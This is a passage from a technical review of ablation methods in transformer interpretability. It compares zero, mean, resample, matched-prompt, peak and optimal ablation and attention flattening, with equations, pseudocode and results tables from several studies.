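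Ahmad and colleagues found that lines fitted to the components' contributions at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. A backup component that switched on only after damage would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and then jump. The result therefore favours the view that ablation releases an existing opposition. But the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the components were single neurons and directions within heads' outputs, which the researchers chose because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

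In that study, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response the researchers checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with its value for the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

Opposition of this kind seems common in ordinary text. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and the later layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. But GPT-2 has backup heads without showing this pattern, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain every case of self-repair.

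Backup heads may also respond to indirect effects of an ablation rather than to the missing output itself. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As it removes more heads, the backups contribute more, and the heads that normally suppress copying almost stop doing so. In a separate test, it removes the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the backup heads' inputs. The backups then contribute about the same as before or slightly less, so losing this direct input alone doesn't make them contribute more.

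The evidence from other models is encouraging but weaker than that from GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues used their ranking to complete circuits of induction heads in eight of them. The ranking beat a random choice of heads in all eight, but beat adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### Replacements that keep the signal

An ablation can also have a small effect because the replacement value still contains useful information. This usually happens when the replacement is an average over the task's own prompts, as with the head that detects repetition. A small effect under mean ablation therefore shows only that the *variation* in the head's output across the reference set matters little.

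Zero ablation removes the average too, but zero can itself resemble a strong signal. Suppose that a neuron outputs 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, and that later layers treat anything below 5 as a sign of falsehood. Setting the neuron to 0 makes every statement look very false. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to a strength of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

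where $a$ is the neuron's value on the statement, $a'$ its value on the opposite statement and $m$ the midpoint of the two. For a true statement, zero ablation gives $\lambda = -5$. For a false one it gives $\lambda = 5$, which is the right signal at five times its normal strength. On a test set made up mostly of false statements, zeroing this neuron could improve the model's score and make a useful neuron look harmful.

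In the example, replacing the neuron's output with 5, its mean over a balanced set, avoids this. But in real data the values differ from pair to pair. If one true statement gives 6.2 and its false version gives 6.0, replacing either value with 5 makes the statement look false. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe zero, mean and resample ablation as doses that the researcher doesn't control.

### The case for zero ablation

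Park and colleagues say they chose zero ablation partly because they had practical difficulties with mean ablation. They also wanted to know how benchmark scores change when a head's whole contribution is removed. Mean ablation doesn't measure this because it leaves the average contribution in place.

This argument is sound. Suppose a head's output signals to later layers that the prompt is a mathematics problem. The signal is constant across a set of mathematics problems, so averaging over them would preserve it, and mean ablation would miss a contribution that may be essential. This could be one reason mean ablation barely distinguished between the two groups of heads in the pilot.

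Zero ablation is the right choice for someone who plans to delete a head and put nothing in its place. The smaller model will run with zeros there, so any disruption of later layers should count. Zero ablation is a poor choice for finding out what information about the current text a head passes on, because the same disruption makes the head look more important than it is. For this question, replacing the head's output with its mean over prompts that vary in the relevant information is a better starting point.

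Choosing a replacement value is harder when testing whether a head signals the task itself. Zeroing the head's output removes that signal, but also removes any constant that the head outputs on all text. Replacing the output with a mean over many different tasks keeps the constant and removes most of the signal for any one task. If this mean hurts performance nearly as much as zeros do, but a mean over the task's own prompts hurts it little, the head probably carries a signal about the task. If only zeros hurt performance, the later layers probably depend on the constant.

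Even when zero ablation suits the question, the performance measure can hide what a head contributes. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of visible reasoning. With the reasoning turned off, they zeroed heads that appeared only in the circuits for that mode. Scores rose on four of five benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, the score rose from 30.0 to 36.6, or about two more problems out of 30.

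These scores came from single attempts. When Park and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the intact model had a slight advantage. They suggest that the extra heads help the model explore different approaches, which would mostly not show up in a score based on one attempt.

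## Choosing a less harmful replacement value

A researcher can overwrite a head's whole output with values other than zeros or the mean. One option is the head's output on another text, so that later layers receive the kind of vector they normally get. Another is a constant chosen to do less harm, such as the head's most common output or the value that changes the model's predictions least.

### Outputs from a random text

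To resample-ablate a head, a researcher draws a second text at random, runs the model on it, stores the head's output at each position and inserts those outputs into the run on the test text. This requires one extra forward pass per test text. The researcher also needs a rule for aligning texts of different lengths. Li and Janson keep only the beginning of the second text if it is longer than the test text, and put padding tokens in front of it if it is shorter.

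The researcher can make a new draw for every test text or use one draw for all of them. Both have the same expected effect, but a single draw is a randomly chosen constant, so its result can vary a lot. Gong and colleagues nevertheless kept one draw per head in their search for backup heads, because they wanted to measure how much a head's effect grows after the name movers are removed. If they had made a new draw for the second measurement, the change in replacement value could also have changed the measured effect. Their ranking of backup heads stayed stable whether they used zeros, means, resampled outputs or random numbers with the same mean and spread as the head's own output.

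The main argument for such replacements is that the component only takes values it would actually produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind a behaviour, cites several earlier studies for this argument.

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing, a broader test based on resampling. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the model depends on, such as that a head's output in sentences like the one about Mary and John depends only on which name occurs twice. The researcher then replaces the head's output with its output on a different sentence in which the same name occurs twice. If the hypothesis is right, the swap removes nothing the model uses, so performance should stay the same. For parts of the model that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researcher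 uses outputs from randomly chosen sentences.

A large fall in performance is evidence against the hypothesis. But one run can combine outputs from many different sentences, and the mismatch between them may cause some of the fall. This is the same problem as in the earlier example, where two natural coordinates combined into a point outside the disc.

### Outputs from a matched prompt

A researcher can reduce the mismatch by taking the replacement value from a prompt that differs from the test prompt in only one respect. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the other prompt might be the same sentence with three unrelated names. For prompts about the end date of a war, Li and Janson change the start year so that it ends in "01", so almost any two digits could plausibly complete the end year. Researchers often call this method counterfactual ablation or activation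 patching, although the second term also covers other replacements.

Matching the words makes a large difference. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit under each kind of replacement and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's. The date prompts all follow one template, so even a random date prompt shares most of its words with the test prompt. The divergence on these was 0.056 with random prompts, about 2.7 times the 0.021 with matched ones. The prompts with names follow several templates, and random prompts gave a divergence of 1.78, about 9 times the 0.19 from matched ones.

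This method also takes one extra forward pass per prompt, but someone has to write the pairs, and for some questions no good pair exists. To study the word "not", a researcher might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so the head's output at "city" would replace its output at "in". Changing the order of two directions ("turn left, then walk forward") causes the same problem.

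The choice of matched prompt also determines what the experiment tests. A prompt with random names removes the head's information about which names are in the sentence, while a prompt with the same two names in exchanged roles removes only its information about which name is repeated. The head's output still reflects everything the two prompts share, so a small effect shows only that the changed fact matters little.

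The choice of pair doesn't always change the conclusion. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, detects repeated segments. It compared four ways of disrupting the repeats, and the choice affected the circuits' size more than their mechanism.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also found that simpler replacements gave the same results as matched prompts. The model sees worked sums whose answers are all one too large, and continues the pattern. Replacing certain heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt of ordinary sums lowered accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary answers to 100%. Zero ablation and mean ablation of the same heads gave the same scores. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads to add the extra one. But the scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the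 experiment couldn't have shown whether one method disturbs the model more than the others.

### When a realistic value misleads

A head's output on another text is the kind of input the later layers normally receive, but it carries that text's content. In the soup example, the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and only one head carries the soup's location. Suppose we replace that head's output with its output on a sentence drawn at random from the example's two sentences. Half the time the location is the same and nothing changes, but otherwise the model receives the wrong location and gives the right answer a probability of only 10%.

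| Replacement | Average loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | – |
| Constant that leaves both answers at 50% | 0.693 | 0.588 |
| Output on a random sentence | 1.204 | 1.099 |
| Output on the opposite sentence | 2.303 | 2.197 |

The constant and the random sentence both remove all the information about where the soup is, but the random sentence raises the loss nearly twice as much. The extra loss comes from a false message about the soup, which the later layers process correctly. In Li and Janson's extreme example, the model is always certain, so a wrong message makes it give the right answer a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite.

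In the last row of the table, the head's output still depends on the test sentence, since it always indicates the opposite location, so this swap doesn't remove the head's signal. It is a good test of whether the head carries the location, but its effect is a poor measure of how much worse the model does without the head. If the logits respond in proportion to the signal, a swap with the opposite sentence changes the logit difference twice as much as a swap with a neutral one, such as a sentence that doesn't mention where the soup is. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, the opposite sentence sets the signal's strength to −1 and the neutral one sets it to 0. Li and Janson use neutral prompts, while many of the prompts that Mueller and colleagues supply push the model towards a different answer, so effects from the two can't be compared directly.

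### The most common value

Peak ablation avoids importing another text's content by using a constant, and tries to choose one that the later layers often receive. Pochinkov and colleagues apply it to single neurons in the heads' outputs. They record a neuron's values over a dataset, sort them into bins of equal width $\epsilon$, and find the bin with the most values. If that bin starts at $y_k$, the replacement is its midpoint:

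$$c_{\text{peak}} = y_k + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

Like computing the mean, this takes one pass over the dataset. If the bins are very narrow, chance determines which one is fullest, and if they are very wide, the midpoint is imprecise.

To compare the methods, Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none were left. They did this with three random selections in each of four models. Mistral 7B and OPT 1.3B predict the next token, RoBERTa Large fills in missing words, and a vision transformer (ViT) classifies images. They tested the language models on 100,000 tokens of text and the vision model on 1,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent after ablating 50% or 90% of the neurons.

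| | Mistral, 50% | Mistral, 90% | RoBERTa, 50% | RoBERTa, 90% | ViT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 51.30 | 11.70 | 52.55 | 6.37 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 49.71 | 10.84 | 51.10 | 10.46 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 48.03 | 9.53 | 48.69 | 11.20 | 48.65 |
| Resampled | 17.93–27.01 | 1.03–7.41 | 16.10–24.83 | 2.26–7.55 | 39.29 |

In Mistral at 50%, peak ablation lowers performance by 8.75 points and zero ablation by 12.02. Since both remove the same information, at least 3.27 points of the zero-ablation drop, or about 27%, are over-penalisation, as is about 15% of the mean-ablation drop. Peak ablation is therefore a modest improvement in Mistral. In the vision model, the three constants give results within a point of each other, while the results for each vary by 2.5 to 5.4 points between random selections.

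In RoBERTa at 90%, however, peak ablation does worse than mean and zero ablation. We can conclude little from this because the model no longer works. Its loss is between 11 and 21 under every method, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 it would get by guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens.

Pochinkov and colleagues took the substitute values for resampling from random characters, random tokens or text written by OPT, and from random pixels for the vision model. Most of these inputs are nothing like the test data, which may partly explain resampling's low scores. The researchers point out that causal scrubbing instead resamples within a task whose prompts share a template. But strange inputs can't be the whole explanation, because in Mistral the substitutes from generated text, the most natural of the three text sources, did the most damage (17.93%), although they did the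 least in OPT at 50%.

Peak ablation has a further weakness when applied to a whole head. It finds the peak of each neuron separately, and the head may never output all the peak values at once. Suppose a head has two neurons and four equally common outputs: $(0,3)$, $(0,5)$, $(3,0)$ and $(5,0)$. Each neuron is 0 half the time, so peak ablation sets both to 0, but the head never outputs $(0,0)$.

The result also depends on how the model happens to store the head's output. Asiaee argues that a method for simplifying networks should treat two networks that compute the same function in the same way. A head can store its output in many equivalent forms. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$ leaves the head's contribution to the residual stream unchanged:

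$$W_O R^{-1}\,(R z) = W_O z$$

The mean of $Rz$ is $R$ times the mean of $z$, so mean ablation gives the same result in every form. Zero ablation does too, but the result of peak ablation can depend on the form. For example, if the two-neuron head stored the sum and the difference of its numbers instead, the sum would be 3 or 5, so its peak would move away from 0.

### The constant that does the least harm

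Optimal ablation skips the question of what a typical output looks like and searches directly for the constant that does the least damage. Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's predictions on prompt $x$, and $M(x; c)$ for its predictions when a researcher fixes the head's output at $c$. Li and Janson define the optimal constant as

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; g(c), \qquad g(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x; c)\big) \right]$$

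where $D$ is the set of prompts for the task. The effect of the ablation is $g(c^*)$. It measures the distance from the model's original predictions, not from the right answers, so it also counts changes that happen to improve the model.

There is no formula for $c^*$ in a real model, but a researcher can find a good constant with the method that trains neural networks, gradient descent:

```
c = the head's mean output over the training prompts
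store the intact model's predictions on those prompts

repeat several thousand times:
    take a small batch of the prompts
    run the model with the head's output fixed at c
    loss = average KL divergence from the stored predictions
    c = c - step_size * (gradient of the loss with respect to c)

effect = the same loss, measured on new prompts
```

Li and Janson fit the constant without changing the model's weights. They fit it before the output projection, where a head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers instead of 768. This leaves fewer numbers to fit and keeps the constant among the vectors that the head could output. They don't replace the head's output at the first position because that position holds the same padding token in every prompt, so the output there carries no information.

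For single heads, they fit a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt and one shared constant after that. For circuits, they use one constant at all positions except the first. The second version also works on ordinary text, where corresponding words don't fall at the same position.

Gradient descent may not find the best constant. In toy case B, the mean is 0 and the slope of the loss there is also 0, so a search that starts at the mean never moves, even though $+1$ and $-1$ are both perfect. The effect measured with the constant a search finds is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest possible effect. Starting the search from several points, such as the head's outputs on a few real prompts, would reduce the risk of missing the best constant.

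### Why zeros, means and random outputs can't do less damage

Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never has a larger effect than zero, mean or resample ablation, or any other ablation whose replacement value is independent of the test prompt.

Let $A$ be the replacement. It may be random, but it doesn't depend on $x$. If $A$ happens to take the value $c$, the expected damage over all prompts is $g(c)$, the function defined above. This step needs the independence: if $A$ depended on $x$, knowing that $A = c$ would say something about the prompt, and the average would no longer run over the whole of $D$. The overall damage is the average over the possible values of $A$:

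$$\Delta_A = \mathbb{E}_A\left[g(A)\right]$$

By definition, $g(c^*) \le g(c)$ for every $c$. An average of numbers that are all at least $g(c^*)$ is also at least $g(c^*)$, so

$$g(c^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A\left[g(A)\right] = \Delta_A$$

$A$ is always 0 in zero ablation, always $\mu$ in mean ablation, and the head's output on an independent prompt in resample ablation.

The proof doesn't cover matched prompts, whose outputs depend on the test prompt. It also assumes that the researcher measures the damage with the same metric and on the same kind of prompt as during the search. For example, a constant fitted to minimize the KL divergence could lower the logit difference more than the mean does. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the mean varies by position and the fitted constant doesn't, because a search over single constants doesn't include such a mean.

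### What the fitted constants showed

Li and Janson compared six replacements on the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the prompts with names. For each replacement, the table gives the average effect over these components and, for the median component, the optimal effect as a share of that replacement's effect. It also shows how closely each replacement's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

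| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with other names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Resampling did more damage than mean ablation, even though its replacement values are realistic. Optimal ablation and matched prompts have nearly the same effect on the median component, but the average effect of matched prompts is more than eight times as large. A minority of components must account for that gap, plausibly because they carry the names and the matched prompt gives later layers names that aren't in the sentence.

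Zero ablation also gives a different order of importance, so the choice of replacement affects more than the size of the effects. However, nobody knows the true order. Li and Janson treat matched prompts as the best of the earlier methods, and the 0.907 figure shows only that optimal ablation agrees with matched prompts, not that either method is right.

They then used fitted constants (optimal ablation) to evaluate circuits, which they define as sets of connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. On the task with names, they compared the best circuit found under each method when 1,000 connections were left intact. With optimal ablation, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled outputs.

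Under the other three methods, a computer search found circuits that were smaller than the one researchers had worked out by hand for the same task and had a KL divergence 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower. Li and Janson infer that the manual circuit contains most of the right components and that the other methods' replacement values inflate its KL divergence. This is reasonable, but it assumes the manual circuit is roughly correct.

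Li and Janson also studied where GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalls facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The usual method, causal tracing, hides the subject by adding random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", then restores one component's original output and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Li and Janson hid the subject with a fitted constant instead. On test prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had probably left some information about the subject.

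Recovery varied more between layers with the constant than with noise. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Li and Janson had chosen each constant to make the recovery as complete as possible, but the low recovery in the middle layers shows that this didn't inflate every figure.

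### Objections to fitted constants

The constant is fitted to the task, so it can contain part of the answer. Suppose that 90% of the soup sentences have the soup on the table, and that the intact model is always right and certain. The best constant then makes the model give "colder" a probability of 90% every time. The average loss is

$$-0.9 \log 0.9 - 0.1 \log 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

nats, compared with 0.693 for a constant that leaves the model undecided. The head's measured importance is less than half of what it would be on a balanced set of sentences, though the head does the same job in both. Balancing the answers avoids this, as it does for mean ablation.

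Li and Janson concede that a fitted constant may also make the model solve the task with mechanisms it didn't previously use, but they doubt that a model has many such mechanisms for a complex task. The method doesn't require the constant to resemble a real output, so minimizing the loss could produce an unnatural value that helps by activating a hidden pathway.

Li and Janson tested part of this worry by fitting constants around randomly chosen circuits. If the constants alone could make the model perform the task, random circuits would do well. On the prompts with names, random circuits had an average KL divergence of 2.72 from the full model, while the optimised circuit had 0.18. The constants helped the random circuits, which had a divergence of 4.53 under mean ablation, but not nearly enough for them to perform the task. Li and Janson stopped the fitting after 200 batches, although they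 report that random circuits tended to improve little with more.

Even the best constant may do damage of its own. If a head always sends a strong, precise signal, there may be no value that later layers treat as "no information", and every constant will disrupt their computation on some prompts. The effect measured with the best constant can then still overstate the harm from losing the head's information.

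The last objection to optimal ablation is the amount of computation it needs. Computing a mean takes one pass over the reference set, while fitting a constant takes thousands of forward and backward passes for every head or circuit. Li and Janson train for 10,000 batches when they evaluate a circuit. Mueller and colleagues say that optimal ablation becomes impractically slow as models grow. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation and lists optimal ablation among the alternatives, but it repeats its main experiments with the mean.

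### Independent tests

Mueller and colleagues found little advantage in using fitted constants to search for circuits. They scored a model's connections using three kinds of replacement, built circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring connections, and measured how much each circuit's behaviour differed from the full model's.

| Model and task | Random circuits | Mean | Optimal | Matched prompts |
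|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Matched prompts score best, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the benchmark also uses matched prompts to evaluate the circuits. Another of their tests, which doesn't have this bias, uses a small model trained to contain a known circuit and checks how often a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The mean did so 78% of the time, optimal constants 77% and matched prompts 73%.

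The benchmark does not fully test optimal ablation. Li and Janson fit the constants together with the circuit, but Mueller and colleagues fitted them beforehand to save computing time. They also estimated the effect of each connection from the slope of the score at the original output, instead of inserting the constants into the model. This straight-line estimate can miss how the model responds to the constant itself, which is what makes the constant optimal.

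In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem by looking at the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. A circuit that explains how the model chooses should make the same mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues checked how often the manual circuit of 26 heads did. In the third row below, the replacement values come from a sentence with the same template and three different names.

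| Values outside the circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal constants | about 100% | 10.0% |
| Means | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Outputs on another sentence | 91.2% | 40.6% |

With optimal constants, the circuit almost always gives the right name, including in 90% of the cases where the full model doesn't. The circuit still matches the model closely on average, because the model makes mistakes on less than 1% of the sentences. The search for the constants minimises the average mismatch over all sentences, so these rare cases have little influence on the constants it finds.

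The 40.6% isn't clearly better. Outputs from another sentence also make the circuit choose the wrong name in about 9% of the sentences that the model gets right. The model's own mistakes tend to be close calls, where a random disturbance easily changes the choice, so some of the agreement is probably due to chance.

The main cause of the missing mistakes seems to be the circuit rather than the constants. On a separate test set under mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored selected heads at selected positions, making 63 additions in total. This raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other sentences fell by only 0.4 points. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of agreement, reproduced only 20.4% of them. The omitted heads therefore carried information about particular sentences that no constant could supply.

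Optimal constants don't always reproduce the fewest mistakes, either. They did slightly better than the mean for circuits from two of the three automated methods. But the manual circuit shows that the optimal effect over a whole task can be very small even when some heads decide the outcome in a minority of cases.

### Constants in smaller models

Researchers who shrink models also use constants. García-Carrasco and colleagues deleted heads and kept their average contributions as fixed vectors. Any other constant would work in the same way.

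The slope-and-curvature approximation from Asiaee gives a cheaper way to choose the constant for a single unit. For each sample $s$, let $a_s$ be the unit's real value, $g_s$ the slope of the loss at that value and $h_s$ its curvature. The constant that minimises the approximate loss is

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

If the loss is the KL divergence from the intact model, every slope is zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when the unit has its real value. The formula then reduces to an average weighted by curvature. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on half the samples, with a curvature of 1, and 1 on the other half, with a curvature of 3. The weighted average is 0.75, compared with a mean of 0.5. For a head, whose output is a vector, the curvatures become matrices, and the weighted average could be a better starting point for gradient descent than the mean.

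Asiaee's experiments concern units in vision models, so they give no direct evidence about heads. They show that later training can easily hide the effect of the choice of constant. After units were removed from the last block of a small vision transformer and the rest was fine-tuned, accuracy was within 0.7 points of the original 84.62% for every method, including one that removed units at random.

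Training can also make zero a harmless value. If a model trains with dropout on its heads, the later layers often receive zeros in place of a head's output and learn to treat them as a missing signal. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would then measure the loss of information accurately, but they don't recommend retraining a model for this purpose. Retraining produces a different model, and dropout trains it to spread the same work over many heads, so ablating any one of them would have less effect.

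## Disturbing only part of what a head does

Overwriting a head's whole output can show that the model needs something the head supplies, but not what. Researchers often want to test a narrower claim, such as that a head matters because it finds the subject of a verb. To do that, they must change only the part of the computation that the claim is about.

A head's output is a weighted average of values, so a researcher can change the weights and keep the values, scale the output, or remove one component of it. They can also zero the whole output but prevent the change from affecting part of the later computation.

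| Intervention | What changes | What stays | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention flattening | The head's weights become equal | The values | The head has to select particular tokens |
| Averaged pattern | The weights become their average over other texts | The values and any fixed positional habit | The head has to adapt its selection to the text |
| Token masking | Chosen tokens get no weight | The values and the relative weights of other tokens | The head has to read those tokens |
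| Pattern-preserving ablation | The head's output becomes zero | Later heads' attention weights | The head matters for more than directing later attention |
| Soft gate | The strength of the output | Its direction | The head helps, given how strong the others are |
| Removing a direction | One component of the output | Everything at right angles to it | The head acts through that component |

### Attention flattening

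Attention flattening makes a head attend equally to all permitted tokens. Write $s_j$ for the head's query–key score at position $j$, and multiply every score by a number $\beta$ between 1 and 0:

$$\alpha_j(\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_k}}, \qquad \frac{\alpha_i(\beta)}{\alpha_j(\beta)} = e^{\beta (s_i - s_j)}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the head has its usual weights. As $\beta$ shrinks toward 0, the exponent on the right approaches 0, so the ratio of any two weights approaches 1. At $\beta = 0$ every term in the softmax is $e^0 = 1$, so each of the $n$ permitted tokens gets a weight of $1/n$. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a ratio of 4. Halving the scores lowers the ratio to 2 and gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.33, and setting the scores to zero gives 0.5 and 0.5.

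The scores have to shrink before the model applies its causal mask, which hides later tokens by setting their scores to $-\infty$ or a very large negative number. Multiplying $-\infty$ by zero gives an undefined result, and multiplying a large negative number by zero removes the mask, so the head can attend to later tokens. Setting the weights to equal values directly avoids both errors. Setting all the weights to 0 after the softmax is a different intervention, because the head then outputs a vector of zeros, as in zero ablation.

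A flattened head outputs

$$o_t = W_O\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \le t} v_j$$

This average still depends on the text, and it keeps any constant built into the values, such as the vector $b_V$ in GPT-2, because the weights still sum to one. But the head no longer selects which tokens to attend to. If it carried the soup's location by attending to "stove" or "table", that word now makes up 5% of the average in a text of 20 tokens and 0.1% in a text of 1,000. On long texts, flattening can therefore erase the location almost as thoroughly as replacing the head's output with a constant would, while on short ones it may leave a usable trace.

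The equal average can also be unlike anything the head normally outputs. If the head usually copies a single value, and the values vary independently around their mean, an equal average over $n$ of them deviates from that mean by only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a single value does, or a tenth as much over 100 tokens. This unusual output may disrupt later layers, so the drop in performance under flattening can also overstate the head's importance.

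### What a flattened head can still compute

Some tasks need little selection. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers of two or four heads, to decide whether a string of parentheses was valid. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and proper nesting.

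Li and colleagues then flattened every head in each model at once. On new strings of the same kind as in training, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. They suggest that the models may contain backup mechanisms, but the flattened heads may also have kept comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. If an opening parenthesis has a value of $+1$ and a closing one a value of $-1$, the equally weighted average is zero exactly when the counts match. Every invalid training string had unequal counts, so comparing them was enough to tell valid strings from invalid ones.

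The two rules give different answers on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't properly nested. On these strings, flattening had large effects on accuracy, as scored by the nesting rule. Accuracy fell in models with heads that attended to positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, as one would expect if those heads helped to detect bad nesting. It rose in models with heads that, on these strings, attended to all the other positions. Both attention patterns track nesting, and both were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, but only heads with the first pattern supported the rule.

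The researchers flattened all the heads together, so this experiment alone can't show which heads caused the effects. But ablating one head at a time and using mean ablation both produced the same overall pattern. The effects on familiar strings and on the new ones were only weakly correlated ($\rho = 0.24$), so a small drop under flattening can mean that the test prompts didn't require selection.

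### Keeping the first token's weight

Plain flattening is a particular problem for heads that put most of their attention on the first token. If such a head has 95% of its weight there, flattening it over 100 tokens raises the total weight on the other tokens from 5% to 99%. If the first token's value is close to zero, a head that added almost nothing now adds an average of all 100 tokens' values. Any resulting damage is weak evidence of what the head normally does.

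The usual remedy is to keep the first token's weight and spread only the rest. Numbering the first token 0, the new weights at position $t \ge 1$ are

$$\alpha'_{t,0} = \alpha_{t,0}, \qquad \alpha'_{t,j} = \frac{1 - \alpha_{t,0}}{t} \quad (1 \le j \le t)$$

Suppose a head's attention weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The first token's weight stays at 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is divided equally among the other four tokens, so each gets 0.1. Plain flattening would give each of the five tokens 0.2.

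Unlike plain flattening, this version preserves how far the head is from resting. If an induction head puts 95% of its weight on the first token when nothing repeats and 10% when something does, the weight on the other tokens still jumps from 5% to 90% at a repetition. A later layer could use that jump even though the head no longer selects the right token. A small effect is therefore weaker evidence that a head is unimportant if the head works as a detector than if it copies a particular word.

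### Flattening heads that follow syntax

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, used the version that keeps the first token's weight to test heads whose attention follows grammatical relations. In "He sat on the chair", one head might link "chair" to "sat" and another "on" to "sat". For each relation, the researchers ranked GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads by how often the word a head attended to most was the related one, using a corpus of parsed English sentences. They flattened the top 10% of each ranking separately, then both sets together.

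They measured accuracy on BLiMP, where the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, and on LAMBADA, where it has to predict the last word of a passage from the wider context. The table gives the drops in percentage points.

| Flattened heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for verb and noun ("sat", "chair") | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for verb and preposition ("sat", "on") | 4.81 | 25.17 |
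| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these drops were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B on LAMBADA, so more of that drop may come from flattening so many heads at once.

Flattening is narrower than replacing the whole output, but these results show that it isn't always mild. The heads kept their values and their weight on the first token, and the model still lost 33 points on LAMBADA. (The two columns aren't on the same scale, because guessing gives 50% on BLiMP and almost nothing on LAMBADA.)

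It is less clear that the damage comes from losing syntax. Nearly half the verb–preposition pairs in the corpus are neighbouring words, compared with 2% of the verb–noun pairs. A head that always attends to the previous token would therefore score well on verb–preposition pairs without following grammar. When Sashida and colleagues left out neighbouring words, the best verb–preposition score in GPT-2 XL fell from 0.711 to 0.566, so some heads do seem to track the relation over a distance. But they chose which heads to flatten using the original scores, which included neighbouring words.

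The distinction matters for LAMBADA because induction heads typically depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. Flattening those earlier heads could stop the model from detecting a repeated phrase, which would hurt its predictions for reasons unrelated to verbs and prepositions. The experiment is good evidence that the model depends on these heads to select tokens, but weaker evidence that it depends on them to follow grammatical relations.

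### Replacing the pattern with its average

A researcher can separate a fixed habit from a choice that depends on the text by replacing the head's attention pattern with its average over a reference set:

$$\bar\alpha_{t,j} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\left[\alpha_{t,j}(x')\right]$$

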